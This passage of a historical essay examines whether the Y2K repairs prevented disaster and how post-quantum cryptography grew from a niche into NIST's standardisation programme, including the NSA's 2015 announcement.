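Agencies depended on manufacturers to tell them which products would fail, but many would not. A company that vouched for a product could be sued if the product failed, and competitors worried that sharing information might break antitrust law. In January 1998 the Department of Health and Human Services wrote to more than 14,000 makers of medical and laboratory equipment to ask about their products. By August, after a follow-up letter to the makers most likely to have problem products, only a little over 10% had replied.

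The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 gave companies limited legal protection for what they disclosed about Y2K. Several large telephone companies then offered to share what they had learned with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional conferences on faulty chips and ways of testing them. The President's Council credited the Act for this cooperation, though the administration had itself proposed such a law, and the approaching deadline must also have encouraged companies to share information. Still, the Act did address the fear of lawsuits that had kept many companies quiet.

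Publicly traded companies also had to inform their investors. Bennett introduced a bill to require fuller disclosure, and in August 1998 the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, told companies to describe their readiness, costs, risks and contingency plans. In Britain the government set up a body called Action 2000 to press businesses, especially small ones, to prepare. It also published colour-coded ratings of how ready essential services were.

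### What agencies left unrepaired

GAO had warned agencies in 1997 that they might not have the time or staff to repair everything. It advised them to repair critical systems first, then important ones, and to leave marginal ones until later if they had to. To find its critical systems, the Defense Department traced the path of information through each of its main missions and included every system along the way. The agency that runs Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, postponed other computing work, including some changes required by law.

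Agencies wrote contingency plans in case a system was not ready in time or a repair failed. The process in GAO's guide, summarised in IT Law Wiki's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, began with working out how a failure would affect an agency's operations and ended with testing the plan. Each plan set out the agency's essential tasks, the conditions for activating the plan and a way to carry on without the system. In December 1999, for example, Oklahoma, Indiana and Utah had not finished testing their links to a national register of problem drivers. The Transportation Department suggested that these states make new residents wait an extra 30 or 60 days for a licence, or request each driver's record from the previous state.

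By June 1999 OMB had shifted its attention from repairs to contingency plans and to the few systems still in trouble, Nextgov's *OMB stresses Y2K contingencies* (1999) reported. In November Koskinen told Congress that "not every system will be fixed," according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). Six weeks later eight critical federal systems were still unrepaired, most of them used for internal administration. State governments had been further behind. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) reported that by mid-June, 18 of the 48 states with reported figures had finished repairing less than three-quarters of their critical systems. Many federal agencies stopped changing repaired systems before the end of the year, because any change could introduce a new error.

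Officials in the United States and Russia feared that a date error in an early warning system could look like a nuclear missile attack. As a contingency measure, the two countries opened a joint Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December 1999, where officers from both sides could assure each other that neither had launched. The center closed on 15 January 2000.

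### What the repair cost

The federal government's expected bill tripled between 1997 and 1999 because agencies kept finding more work. Independent checks showed that some systems were not ready, and some agencies were late to examine chips in buildings and equipment. In October 1998 Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency money. The final bill was $8.38 billion, including $4.1 billion for the fiscal year that began that month.

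The Defense Department accounted for $3.6 billion of the total and the Treasury, which includes the tax service, for $1.7 billion. The Social Security Administration expected to spend only $39.5 million, or about $128,000 per critical system, compared with $1.7 million per system at the Defense Department. Some of the gap arises because OMB's figures begin in 1996, while Social Security had been working on the problem since 1989. Military systems may well also have been harder to repair.

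Estimates for whole economies are far larger because they include businesses, which had most of the computers. The US Commerce Department put the national cost at about $100 billion, and the consulting firm Gartner forecast a worldwide cost of up to $600 billion. These estimates are also less certain. OMB added up what agencies had spent and budgeted, whereas Gartner made its forecast before most organisations had counted their systems, and it sold advice on the problem.

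Estimates also depend on how replacements are counted. Suppose a company spent $1 million in 1998 on a payroll system that it would otherwise have bought in 2000. It could report the whole million as a Y2K cost, or only the cost of buying two years early, about $140,000 at 8% interest. OMB left out upgrades and replacements that agencies would have made anyway, as well as the federal share of repairs to state systems.

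## Whether the Y2K repair prevented a disaster

In January 2000 computers misread dates in dozens of countries, but very few people came to harm. Either the repairs had removed the danger or the danger had always been small. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the repairs had removed it and that the spending had been necessary. The committee was hardly neutral, since it had spent almost two years urging organisations to do the work, but it also compiled a long list of failures.

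### What failed

A computer system failed at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, at 7 p.m. in Washington on 31 December, midnight Greenwich Mean Time (Myers, 2000, *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails*). The satellites kept working, but the station could not process their data for several hours. Staff then switched to a manual procedure that restored about half of normal capacity, and almost 90% with practice. The normal system was running again on Sunday afternoon, 2 January.

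The Y2K repair itself had caused the outage. Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon explained in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000) of 13 January that the station worked around the clock and engineers would have had to stop it to test the repair from end to end. He said they tested it in sections instead, and one section did not work with another. At a 4 January briefing, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre said that this was the only significant failure among 2,101 mission-critical systems and that its consequences were insignificant. He also said that some of the data "is lost forever", according to Aviation Week's *Information lost after satellite system Y2K failure, Pentagon says*. When a reporter asked Bacon how anyone could know that data nobody had seen was unimportant, he answered that other intelligence systems had been watching too, a claim outsiders could not check.

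A fault in Down's syndrome screening in the Sheffield area of Yorkshire did more harm and took much longer to notice. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how a laboratory computer system used by nine hospitals began to get pregnant women's dates of birth wrong in January 2000, after working perfectly for ten years. The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the system classed some high-risk women as low-risk. More than 150 women received wrong results, and those who should have had further tests were told they didn't need them. The error was discovered only because a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

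Most of the other failures on the Senate committee's list were nuisances. A bank's fault delayed $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, and 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down. A court in Bari, Italy, lost its data for 1999. In Russia's far east, a boiler pump failed and 8,900 people lost their heating. According to the list, more than 15% of small businesses in France had faults in their finance, personnel or production systems, and surveys in Britain found computer failures at about 5% of private firms.

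The committee took these reports from news services and other sources and could not verify each one or confirm that Y2K was the cause. Some published lists were compiled less carefully. Thomas's list includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but the committee's entries for those countries are mostly faults in monitoring and other non-critical systems. The most serious entry is a 45% cut in output at a Ukrainian plant.

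Official reports probably understate Y2K faults, because companies and governments gained nothing by admitting to them. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), created under the United Nations with World Bank money, ran a website where countries could report incidents. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported none, although reliable news services had found some there.

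As with the spy satellites, some of the trouble came from the repairs. Changes meant to prevent Y2K faults filled water bills in Manatee County, Florida, with wrong data, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late. An Australian utility that had replaced its systems in a hurry could no longer send accurate bills or collect direct debits. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. (Thomas was an expert witness in the court case that followed.)

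### Faults found in testing

The faults that engineers found before 2000 were more alarming than those that got through. Britain's Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired because of a fault in the equipment that activates them. When a Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, the security system locked everyone in or out and the payroll time clocks stopped working.

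Tests like these are the best evidence that the repair prevented failures. They are weaker evidence that it prevented a disaster, because a test shows that a system will fail but seldom how long it would take to fix. At Chrysler, the disruption would presumably have been short, because someone would have forced a door. A reactor that shuts down when its computers malfunction has failed safely, though its customers still lose power.

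In one of the few counts available, the food company Kraft tested 832 of the small industrial computers that controlled its production lines and found that about 83 used dates. Of those, 4% had faults, or about three machines, 0.4% of the total. Even three mattered, because Kraft would have had to stop the affected lines and destroy any food it could not be sure was properly cooked. Nobody could tell in advance which machines were faulty, so the company had to check hundreds to find them.

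The forecasts for chips in general were far too high. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. The Senate committee reported that by the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had reduced the estimate by a factor of at least 2,000, to 0.001%. The most frightening predictions, that power stations and water supplies would fail, had relied heavily on these chips failing.

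### The case that most of the spending was wasted

Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K had been wasted. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had already said in the press in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He accepted that a few critical systems needed vigorous repair because they had to run continuously. For the rest he recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only after they break, as organisations do with most software faults.

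Quiggin thought the evidence for this policy was already clear by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had started their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, well before they had finished their repairs, and had no serious trouble, a point he repeated in *An echo of Y2K* (2009). Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implied roughly twice as many in 2000. Quiggin knew of no critical system that had failed in 1999, so his best estimate was that none would fail in 2000 either.

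That calculation is weaker than it seems, because financial years matter to accounting programs, and a quiet July is little evidence that missiles or reactors were safe. Date faults had also already caused serious damage. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, control computers at an aluminium plant subtracted 366 from 366, could not handle the zero and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. Staff at a sister plant in Tasmania heard in time to switch to manual control. This was a leap-year fault rather than a Y2K fault, but Quiggin had cited the lack of publicity about leap years as a sign that date errors were always minor.

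His stronger evidence came from countries and organisations that had done little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. In November a British taskforce advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in either country, or in the many small firms and schools that had made few preparations and in effect fixed their systems only when they failed.

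Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little credit for the money saved, but would take the blame, and perhaps face a lawsuit, if a system failed. Repairing everything was safer for the manager, because a quiet January could always count as success. Lawsuits are a bigger threat in English-speaking countries than in Italy, which may be one reason the alarm was mostly confined to the English-speaking world.

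Anderson (1999), in *The Millennium Bug*, reached a similar conclusion three weeks before the date. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge, had started out worried. In 1996 the possibility of chaos had helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well. In July 1998 he gave his university these rough odds:

| Outcome | Anderson's estimate, July 1998 |
|---|---|
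| Serious national disruption, such as power cuts of more than 48 hours | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as failures of some local utilities | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

The university then had its roughly 150 departments, institutes and colleges list their systems and either test them or ask the suppliers about them. These organisations ran hospital laboratories, particle accelerators, kitchens and a flying unit, so they resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses. Most systems were fine. Many of the faulty ones were personal computers that needed only to have their dates reset by hand in January. Some departments asked for new computers when others planned to reset the same model, and one asked for a microwave oven. Anderson found no fault that would have seriously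 harmed the university's work even if everyone had ignored it until 2000. If an electronic door lock failed, for example, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour.

Anderson acknowledges that the university's most expensive affected equipment, such as its magnetic resonance scanners, would have failed without new software, which the manufacturers supplied in time. His survey therefore shows that the university's own efforts achieved little once its suppliers had done their part, but it can't show what would have happened if the suppliers had waited too.

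### Why those who did little got through

Martyn Thomas, who led the international Y2K services of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche for several years in the 1990s, stresses this point. A company in Milan ran much the same software as one in Chicago, so when American customers forced a supplier to correct a product, the Italian company could get the correction too. Late starters also had better tools. In 1996 repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and people expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. Instead it fell to a few cents because programs had become very good at finding and correcting dates automatically. Thomas has a reason to defend Y2K services, having sold them, but he concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat. Some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock.

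The Senate committee added that multinational companies had repaired their plants abroad and pushed local utilities to do the same. It also said that outsiders had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations abroad set their clocks back to an earlier year. Others switched to manual operation or shut systems down over the holiday, and Hamre noted that their governments were not always inclined to say what had gone wrong.

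Italy had also done some Y2K work. The International Y2K Cooperation Center divided each country's Y2K spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many computers it had. Thomas quotes the results as about $195 per line in the United States and $97 in Italy. These figures understate the gap because they leave out American spending in earlier years. The Commerce Department's estimate of $100 billion for the whole American repair comes to about $580 per line. If Italy did most of its work in 1999, it spent about a sixth as much per line as the United States.

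Quiggin answers some of these objections. He argues that if Italy was safer because it was less computerised, it should also have had more trouble with the old mainframe programs in which the flaw was most common. He also asks why Australia didn't wait if late starters could reuse other people's work, which is a fair question for a country of its size. But countries could not all have waited, because the late starters relied on corrections and tools that other customers had already demanded and paid for.

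The Italian comparison is therefore good evidence that a country could get by with a much smaller programme, provided that others had larger ones, but it doesn't show much about what would have happened without any repairs. Russia and South Korea support even weaker conclusions, because outsiders knew little about what either had done. In early 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem had complained that it was hard to get acceptable assessments from foreign countries. Anderson had heard that Korean companies were doing nothing while similar British ones spent hundreds of millions of pounds. South Korea's reported failures included a loss of heating in about 900 apartments and summonses for 170 people to appear in court in January 1900. These failures were more than a nuisance for the families affected, but far less than the severe disruption that Anderson had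 thought possible.

A comparison within one country avoids some of these problems. Anderson's local water company spent about £30 million on Y2K, while a similar company in the north of England spent about 1% of that. He found it hard to believe that their systems differed enough to explain the gap. The Senate committee's list of British failures includes no water company. One pair of companies is weak evidence, and the northern company may have spent more later, but the difference suggests that some utilities paid far more than they needed to.

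The evidence from small firms and schools is convincing only for organisations like them. Most could go back to paper for a week, and a school closed for the holidays had time to reset its computers. Large banks were in a different position. In 1986 Anderson worked for one that was installing an accounting package with two-digit years. Without repairs, the package would have failed on 180-day deposits in July 1999, 90-day deposits in October, and ordinary current accounts at the new year. The bank had made thousands of changes to the package, so it could not install a corrected version, and it eventually spent a fortune on repairs. In December 1999 Anderson still thought that a large bank might collapse. Neither he nor Quiggin names a big bank or telephone company that left its central systems unrepaired and came through unharmed.

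Fixing on failure also requires somebody to notice the failure and repair it before it does lasting harm. That is possible when a cash register rejects a card. Nobody noticed the failure of the screening system in Yorkshire in time to prevent such harm, because its results looked normal. In the comments on Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems adds that blood samples spoil. A laboratory whose computers stop for two days loses some of its samples and has a backlog of urgent ones.

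The repair therefore probably prevented serious and sometimes dangerous failures in large organisations. The collapse of modern life that some people predicted would have been unlikely even with a much smaller effort. Quiggin and Thomas agree that critical systems needed repair, but much of the money spent on other systems, especially by small organisations, looks wasted.

### Why a quiet New Year fits both accounts

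The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated the difficulty with a parable in *The last word on Y2K* (2000). The town of Hamelin hires rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the town's leaders want to know why they spent the money.

A little arithmetic shows how little the absence of rats can tell them. Suppose that someone starts out thinking it equally likely that Y2K was a real danger and that it was mostly exaggerated. If the danger was real and the repairs were good, there was perhaps a 90% chance of a quiet January among those who had made them. If it was exaggerated, the chance was perhaps 99%. After a quiet January, the probability that the danger was real is

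0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%,

barely less than the 50% at the start. The places that did little are more informative, but only if other people's repairs had not protected them. The percentages below are invented to show the effect.

| Who had a quiet January | Chance of quiet if the danger was real | Chance of quiet if it was exaggerated | Probability afterwards that the danger was real |
|---|---|---|---|
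| Those who made repairs | 90% | 99% | 48% |
| Those who did little, with no help from others' repairs | 20% | 99% | 17% |
| Those who did little, but whose suppliers had corrected their software | 80% | 99% | 45% |

Quiggin and Thomas mostly disagree about whether Italy belongs in the second row or the third. Settling this requires knowing which products the quiet countries used and whether the suppliers had corrected them, so more examples of quiet countries aren't enough.

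Better evidence could have been collected, because companies had found thousands of faults before 2000 and could test unrepaired programs by setting computer clocks forward. An auditor could have fairly estimated what the spending had bought by taking a random sample of those faults and asking how much harm each would have done, how soon somebody would have noticed and how long a repair would have taken. The auditor would also have had to consider how many of the faults would have struck in the same week, when every organisation would have been looking for the same programmers.

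Quiggin found no such study. Australia's official account of its programme, which was estimated to have cost A$12 billion, was 17 pages long. In the United States, the final report of the President's Council was about 30 pages long without its appendices. Neither compared costs with benefits. Thomas later wrote, in an article reprinted by the Gulf Times, that the work had prevented tens of thousands of failures. That is plausible as a count of faults, but it doesn't show how many were serious. Andrew (2000), in *Millennium bug*, already thought it very difficult to say how narrowly a disaster had been avoided.

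### Whether Y2K made later warnings less credible

Thomas says that people now often cite Y2K as an exaggerated threat, or as a reason to ignore experts on matters such as climate change. Quiggin says that most people remember it as a false alarm. Both may well be right, but neither offers a survey or any other measurement. Showing that the quiet outcome made people less willing to heed warnings would require evidence of how far the public trusted such warnings before and after January 2000, or of whether organisations that had spent heavily on Y2K were slower to act on the next warning.

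Anderson is an expert who lost faith in this way, though after an earlier false alarm. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer manufacturers sponsored research claiming that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. Then IRA bombs in London in the 1990s destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, and no firm was reported to have gone out of business. Anderson writes that this made him sceptical of the more extreme Y2K predictions. He still took the problem seriously and spent the next few years collecting data on it.

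The Senate committee expected Y2K to make people more alert to other date problems, including one due in 2038. Many computers count time in seconds from 1970, and in January 2038 the count will become too large for older systems to store. One programmer who commented on Quiggin's article is already changing the systems he works on to prevent this, though he complains that Y2K convinced him the press will criticise any preparation, whatever happens.

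## How post-quantum cryptography grew from a niche into a government programme, 1994 to 2016

In 1994, Shor found a way for a quantum computer to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Cryptographers already had two methods that his algorithm could not break, both from the late 1970s, but hardly anyone used them. Researchers first held a workshop on replacing RSA in 2006, and the US government first asked for candidates in 2016.

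### Methods older than the threat

One of the two methods signs documents using only a hash function, which turns any input into a short string of fixed length and which nobody knows how to reverse. A signer who will later answer a yes-or-no question picks two secret random numbers, one for each answer, and publishes the hash of each. To sign "yes", she reveals the first number, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published one. To forge a "no", someone would have to find a number that produces the second hash. For a longer message, the signer prepares a pair of numbers for each bit.

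Each set of numbers can safely sign only one message, because a second signature reveals more of the secrets and lets a forger combine them. In 1979 Ralph Merkle found a way to verify many one-time keys with a single short public key. The signer hashes each key, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash is left, which becomes the public key. With 1,024 one-time keys, the pairing takes ten rounds, and each signature includes one intermediate hash for each round so that anyone can recompute the final hash and check that the one-time key belongs to the signer.

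A signer who loses track of which keys she has used, for instance after restoring a computer from a backup, may use one twice. *Standardization of post-quantum cryptography* (Lange, 2016) quotes the engineer Adam Langley, who called signatures that require this record-keeping "a huge foot-cannon" for most environments. Oded Goldreich described a version without the record-keeping in 1987, but each signature was about 0.6 megabytes. A later design called SPHINCS, which Lange helped to develop, cut this to 41 kilobytes, still about 640 times the length of a 64-byte elliptic-curve signature.

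The other method, which Robert McEliece published in 1978, encrypts messages with an error-correcting code. Such codes add redundant digits to a message so that the receiver can repair errors caused by a noisy line. The recipient picks a code whose errors she can correct quickly and publishes a scrambled description of it. The sender uses this description to encode a message, then deliberately adds errors, which the recipient removes. The code looks random to everyone else, and nobody knows a fast way to correct errors in a random code, even with a quantum computer.

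The drawback is the size of the public key. In the version that a European research project was recommending by 2016, the sender adds 1,547 check bits to a message of 5,413 bits and then flips 119 of the 6,960 bits. The key has to specify how every check bit depends on every message bit, which takes

5,413 × 1,547 ≈ 8.4 million bits,

or about a megabyte. A common elliptic-curve key takes 32 bytes. Neither Merkle nor McEliece can have been thinking of quantum computers, which physicists began to describe only in the 1980s.

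Two later methods use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. You can describe the same grid by short steps between neighbouring points or by long, nearly parallel steps, but nobody knows a quick way to get from the long steps to the short ones. In 1996 Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman presented NTRU, an encryption system whose private key amounts to a set of short steps. It was fast and had compact keys. Although researchers had broken earlier versions, two American standards bodies adopted it in 2008 and 2010.

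In 2005 Oded Regev introduced a problem called learning with errors. In a toy version, the secret is the pair *x* = 3 and *y* = 5, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23. The owner of the secret publishes equations that are slightly wrong:

4*x* + 7*y* ≈ 2

10*x* + 2*y* ≈ 16

The true remainders are 1 and 17. School algebra recovers the secret values, 3 and 5, from those remainders, but it gives 1 and 3 from the published numbers, which contain small errors. An attacker could try every small error in an example this small, but not in one with hundreds of unknowns. To encrypt one bit, a sender adds up a random selection of the equations and, if the bit is a 1, also adds about half of 23 to the right-hand side. The owner puts in the secret values and reads the bit as 0 if the two sides nearly match, or as 1 if they differ by about half of 23.

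Regev also proved that anyone who could solve typical systems of this kind could use a quantum computer to solve the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. An attack on the encryption would therefore also be a major discovery about lattices, which gave mathematicians some reason to trust the encryption.

### Five families

Cryptographers sort the candidates into families by the problem an attacker would have to solve. *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a later survey by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists five families. Two earlier overviews, *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Chen, Jordan and colleagues, 2016) and *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2015), largely agree on the families' strengths and flaws at the time.

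- Hash-based signatures depend only on the hash function underneath them, and researchers understood their security better than that of any other family. Nobody can undo a hash, so the family offers no encryption.
- Code-based methods force an attacker to correct errors in a code that looks random. Nobody had broken McEliece's original design, but many variants with shorter keys had failed.
- Lattice-based methods force an attacker to find short steps or nearby points in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. They were fast and fairly simple, but researchers struggled to estimate precisely how much work an attack would take.
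- Multivariate methods force an attacker to solve many equations, usually quadratic, in many unknowns at once. Researchers had broken a good number of them, including SFLASH, a signature system that a European project endorsed in 2003 and that fell completely in 2007.
- Isogeny-based methods force an attacker to find a special kind of map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves, which is not the problem that Shor's algorithm solves. They had attracted too little study for Chen and colleagues to have much confidence in them.

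Chen and colleagues doubted that any of these could directly replace RSA, mainly because most had larger keys and might require changes to internet protocols. They also noted that nobody had proved any of them secure against every quantum attack, though nobody has proved RSA secure against ordinary computers either.

### How a community formed

For almost a decade after Shor's discovery, work on these methods had no common name. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein introduced the term "post-quantum cryptography" in 2003, according to Lange. He was one of 12 researchers named in the announcement of the first workshop on the subject, held in Leuven, Belgium, in May 2006. PQCrypto (2006) said the workshop would "begin preparing the cryptographic world" for quantum computers. The physicist Lieven Vandersypen opened it with a talk called "Can quantum computers be built?"

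Nine of the 20 talks at Leuven dealt with multivariate equations and four mainly with lattices. Codes and hash functions had one talk each, and isogenies had none. Several speakers reported successful attacks. Jintai Ding and colleagues had broken a multivariate system presented at another conference earlier that year. Jean-Charles Faugère and Ludovic Perret had taken less than a second to solve a challenge that other cryptographers set in 2003.

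Further PQCrypto meetings followed in Cincinnati in 2008, Darmstadt in 2010 and Taipei in 2011. At about this time, the Lorentz Center's announcement of a Dutch workshop, *Post-Quantum Cryptography and Quantum Algorithms*, described a community that had only "started to form". The field already had a book by then, which Bernstein edited with Johannes Buchmann and Erik Dahmen in 2009. Ray Perlner and David Cooper of NIST published a survey of quantum-resistant methods the same year.

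Industry and large public funders came later. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, held its first workshop on quantum-safe cryptography in 2013. Its third was in Seoul in October 2015, according to ETSI's *QSC Activity Report 2015*. By then ETSI also had a group writing specifications. The group's chairman, Mark Pecen, promised guidance on timing and migration costs, according to Engineering News' *ETSI launches Quantum Safe Cryptography specification group*. The EU included the subject in a call for research proposals in 2014 and funded two projects, PQCRYPTO, which ran from 2015 to 2018, and SAFEcrypto. Japan also funded research.

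More than 140 people attended a NIST workshop in April 2015, and more than 200 attended PQCrypto in Fukuoka, Japan, in February 2016. Because the two meetings drew different audiences, the figures are a better guide to the field's size at the time than to its growth. PQCrypto was also becoming more frequent. It had met about every two years at first, but after Fukuoka the organisers planned the next meeting for 2017.

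Organisations take years to adopt new cryptography, so there was a reason to set standards at once. But the methods people trusted most were big and slow, better ones were probably on the way, and whatever organisations adopted first would be hard to remove. Lange, who worked on PQCRYPTO, wanted to recommend very conservative methods immediately to people who needed to keep secrets for a long time, and to start the slow process of standardisation at the same time. The project's first recommendations for public-key cryptography were updated versions of the two methods from the 1970s, McEliece's encryption and hash-based signatures.

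### The NSA's announcement

NIST's own project began in 2012, when the agency started building a team, according to Chen's *NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*. The project's first large public event was the April 2015 workshop. An NSA announcement four months later got far more attention.

Since 2005 the NSA had published Suite B, a list of public algorithms approved for protecting government secrets. For public-key cryptography, Suite B relied on elliptic curves. On 11 August 2015 the agency wrote on its website that there would be a move to quantum-resistant algorithms "in the not distant future". It advised anyone who had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on them and to prepare for the next change instead. ianG (2015) copied this first version to a mailing list in *NSA has just recommended that Quantum is a threat*. On 19 August the agency published a firmer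 version, *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite*, in which it promised to start the transition itself and wrote that elliptic curves were "not the long term solution many once hoped" they would be.

The NSA had no replacement to offer. It told customers with long-lived secrets to add a layer of encryption with large symmetric keys, which both sides would have to share in advance. Vendors later asked which quantum-resistant public-key method to adopt. The NSA replied that NIST had standardised none and that the agency would not specify one for commercial use in the meantime (quoted in Schneier, 2016, *More Details on the NSA Switching to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography*).

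Cryptographers were astonished, because the NSA had championed elliptic curves for twenty years. At a standards meeting in December 1995, while supporters of RSA were casting doubt on the curves, the NSA's representative left to make a phone call and returned with permission to say that the agency considered them secure enough for the whole US government, including the Federal Reserve. In 2003 the NSA paid $25 million to license 26 patents on them. A quantum computer didn't seem close, either. Schneier (2015), in *NSA Plans for a Post-Quantum World*, guessed that a practical one was 30 to 40 years away.

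### Rival explanations of the NSA's motives

Many people also had reason to distrust the agency. In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden showed an NSA back door in a standard random-number generator. Anyone who knew one secret number could predict the generator's output and recover the keys made with it. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make this generator the default in one of its products. Lange complained that some people were now refusing to use post-quantum cryptography because the NSA wanted them to use it.

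Koblitz and Menezes examined six theories about the announcement. Neal Koblitz is one of the inventors of elliptic-curve cryptography, so he had a stake in its reputation. They ruled out careless drafting because the revised text differed little from the first. They also doubted that the NSA had secret knowledge of a quantum computer. According to the Snowden documents, the agency's work on building a quantum computer was part of a $79.7 million programme, a very small fraction of its budget.

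| Supposed motive | What spoke for it | Koblitz and Menezes's view |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA could break post-quantum methods and wanted the public to adopt them in a hurry | The methods were complicated, and early versions of some had failed | Unlikely, because Russia and China would soon find the same attacks |
| The NSA could break RSA and wanted people to stay with it | Factoring methods had improved greatly over thirty years, and attacks on well-chosen curves had not | Speculative, but perhaps likelier than a break of elliptic curves |
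| The NSA wanted to spare government agencies two upgrades | An NSA official gave this reason | Hard to judge for agencies, and senseless for companies |
| The NSA expected RSA to outlast elliptic curves against quantum computers | RSA has longer keys, so breaking it takes a larger machine | The gap would be too short to plan around |
| The NSA wanted Russia and China to waste money on quantum computers | The United States had outspent the Soviet Union in the Cold War arms race | They describe the theory without endorsing it |
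| The NSA wanted to distance itself from elliptic curves after the Snowden leaks | It consulted neither NIST nor its usual corporate partners, and surprised its own researchers | Plausible, and damaging to the NSA's credibility if true |

One change to the list of approved algorithms was especially puzzling. The NSA had removed P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, but kept the 384-bit P-384. The best general attack on a curve with about *n* points takes roughly √*n* steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256. An attack that took only *n*^(1/3) steps would need about 2⁸⁵ for P-256 and 2¹²⁸ for P-384, so an agency that knew of or feared such an attack would make this change. Bernstein and Lange had published an attack of this kind in 2013, but it was useless in practice because preparing it took *n*^(2/3) steps, about 2¹⁷¹ for P-256, far more than the ordinary attack needs.

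Koblitz and Menezes thought it conceivable that the NSA had found a more efficient version. The agency had once changed a standard hash function without giving a reason, and about ten years later outside researchers found an attack that worked on the original but not the revision. If Valsorda is right that the discovery of December 2026 threatens 256-bit curves, such an attack is more plausible now than it was in 2015, though this doesn't show that the NSA knew of one then. The agency may just have wanted a wider security margin for secrets that must be kept for decades.

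The official explanation has held up better than Koblitz and Menezes expected. *CNSS Issues Memo on Shift to Quantum-Resistant Cryptography* reproduces guidance from July 2015 whose stated purpose was to spare operators of national security systems two major transitions within a short time. The NSA repeated this reason in January 2016 in its *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite and Quantum Computing FAQ*. NSA and NIST officials also discussed their plans with a federal advisory board in October 2015, as the agenda published by NIST (2015) shows. According to the minutes, the announcement was abrupt because a rule requiring elliptic curves was due to take effect that month. The NSA worried that conscientious partners would obey the rule and pay for an upgrade they would soon have to replace.

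That deadline explains the timing and the strange advice. Koblitz and Menezes had objected that the statement was aimed at the general public, but its wording addresses the NSA's customers, partners and vendors. All this evidence comes from the agency itself, so we can't rule out that it also wanted to escape the Snowden scandal. The evidence also doesn't explain why P-256 disappeared. Still, an expiring budget decision seems a more likely cause than a secret mathematical breakthrough.

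### NIST's report and the call for proposals

NIST announced its plan for new standards in February 2016 and published a report by Chen and colleagues on 28 April. Chen and colleagues noted that deploying the public-key cryptography then in use had taken almost 20 years. They concluded that preparation had to begin at once, whether or not anyone could estimate when a quantum computer would arrive. They told federal agencies to be ready to abandon the old methods in as little as ten years. Until then, agencies were to work on crypto-agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly and without redesigning the system.

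Chen and colleagues also explained why NIST was acting in 2016. Recent experiments had brought the error rates of small quantum devices below about 1%, the level at which, in theory, error correction can keep a long calculation reliable. These results and the NSA's announcement had raised interest in the subject. They thought NIST might not get such a chance to work with researchers again until the danger was imminent.

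NIST published a draft call for proposals on 2 August 2016, "after about four years of preparation" (Chen and Moody, *Towards Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, 2016). In the official notice, NIST argued that the transition to post-quantum cryptography had to happen well before anyone built a large quantum computer, so that whatever an attacker later decrypted would no longer be sensitive. It issued the final call that December. Researchers had until 30 November 2017 to submit methods for encryption, key establishment and signatures, and NIST then took years to choose among them.

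The NSA was more closely involved than the public knew. Bernstein later sued NIST for its records, and *NSA-NIST-PQC FOIA highlights* names 11 NSA employees on the team behind NIST's project address, more than NIST had on it. NIST also scheduled two undisclosed meetings with the NSA in January 2016. Bernstein is an interested party, and being on a team doesn't show who made its decisions. NIST seems to have kept to its own view on one point. An NSA reviewer of the draft report questioned the need for more analysis before recommending any post-quantum method, and asked when a lack of known attacks would be enough. In the published version, NIST still called for more research first, with a partial exception for hash-based signatures.

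### What made the field grow

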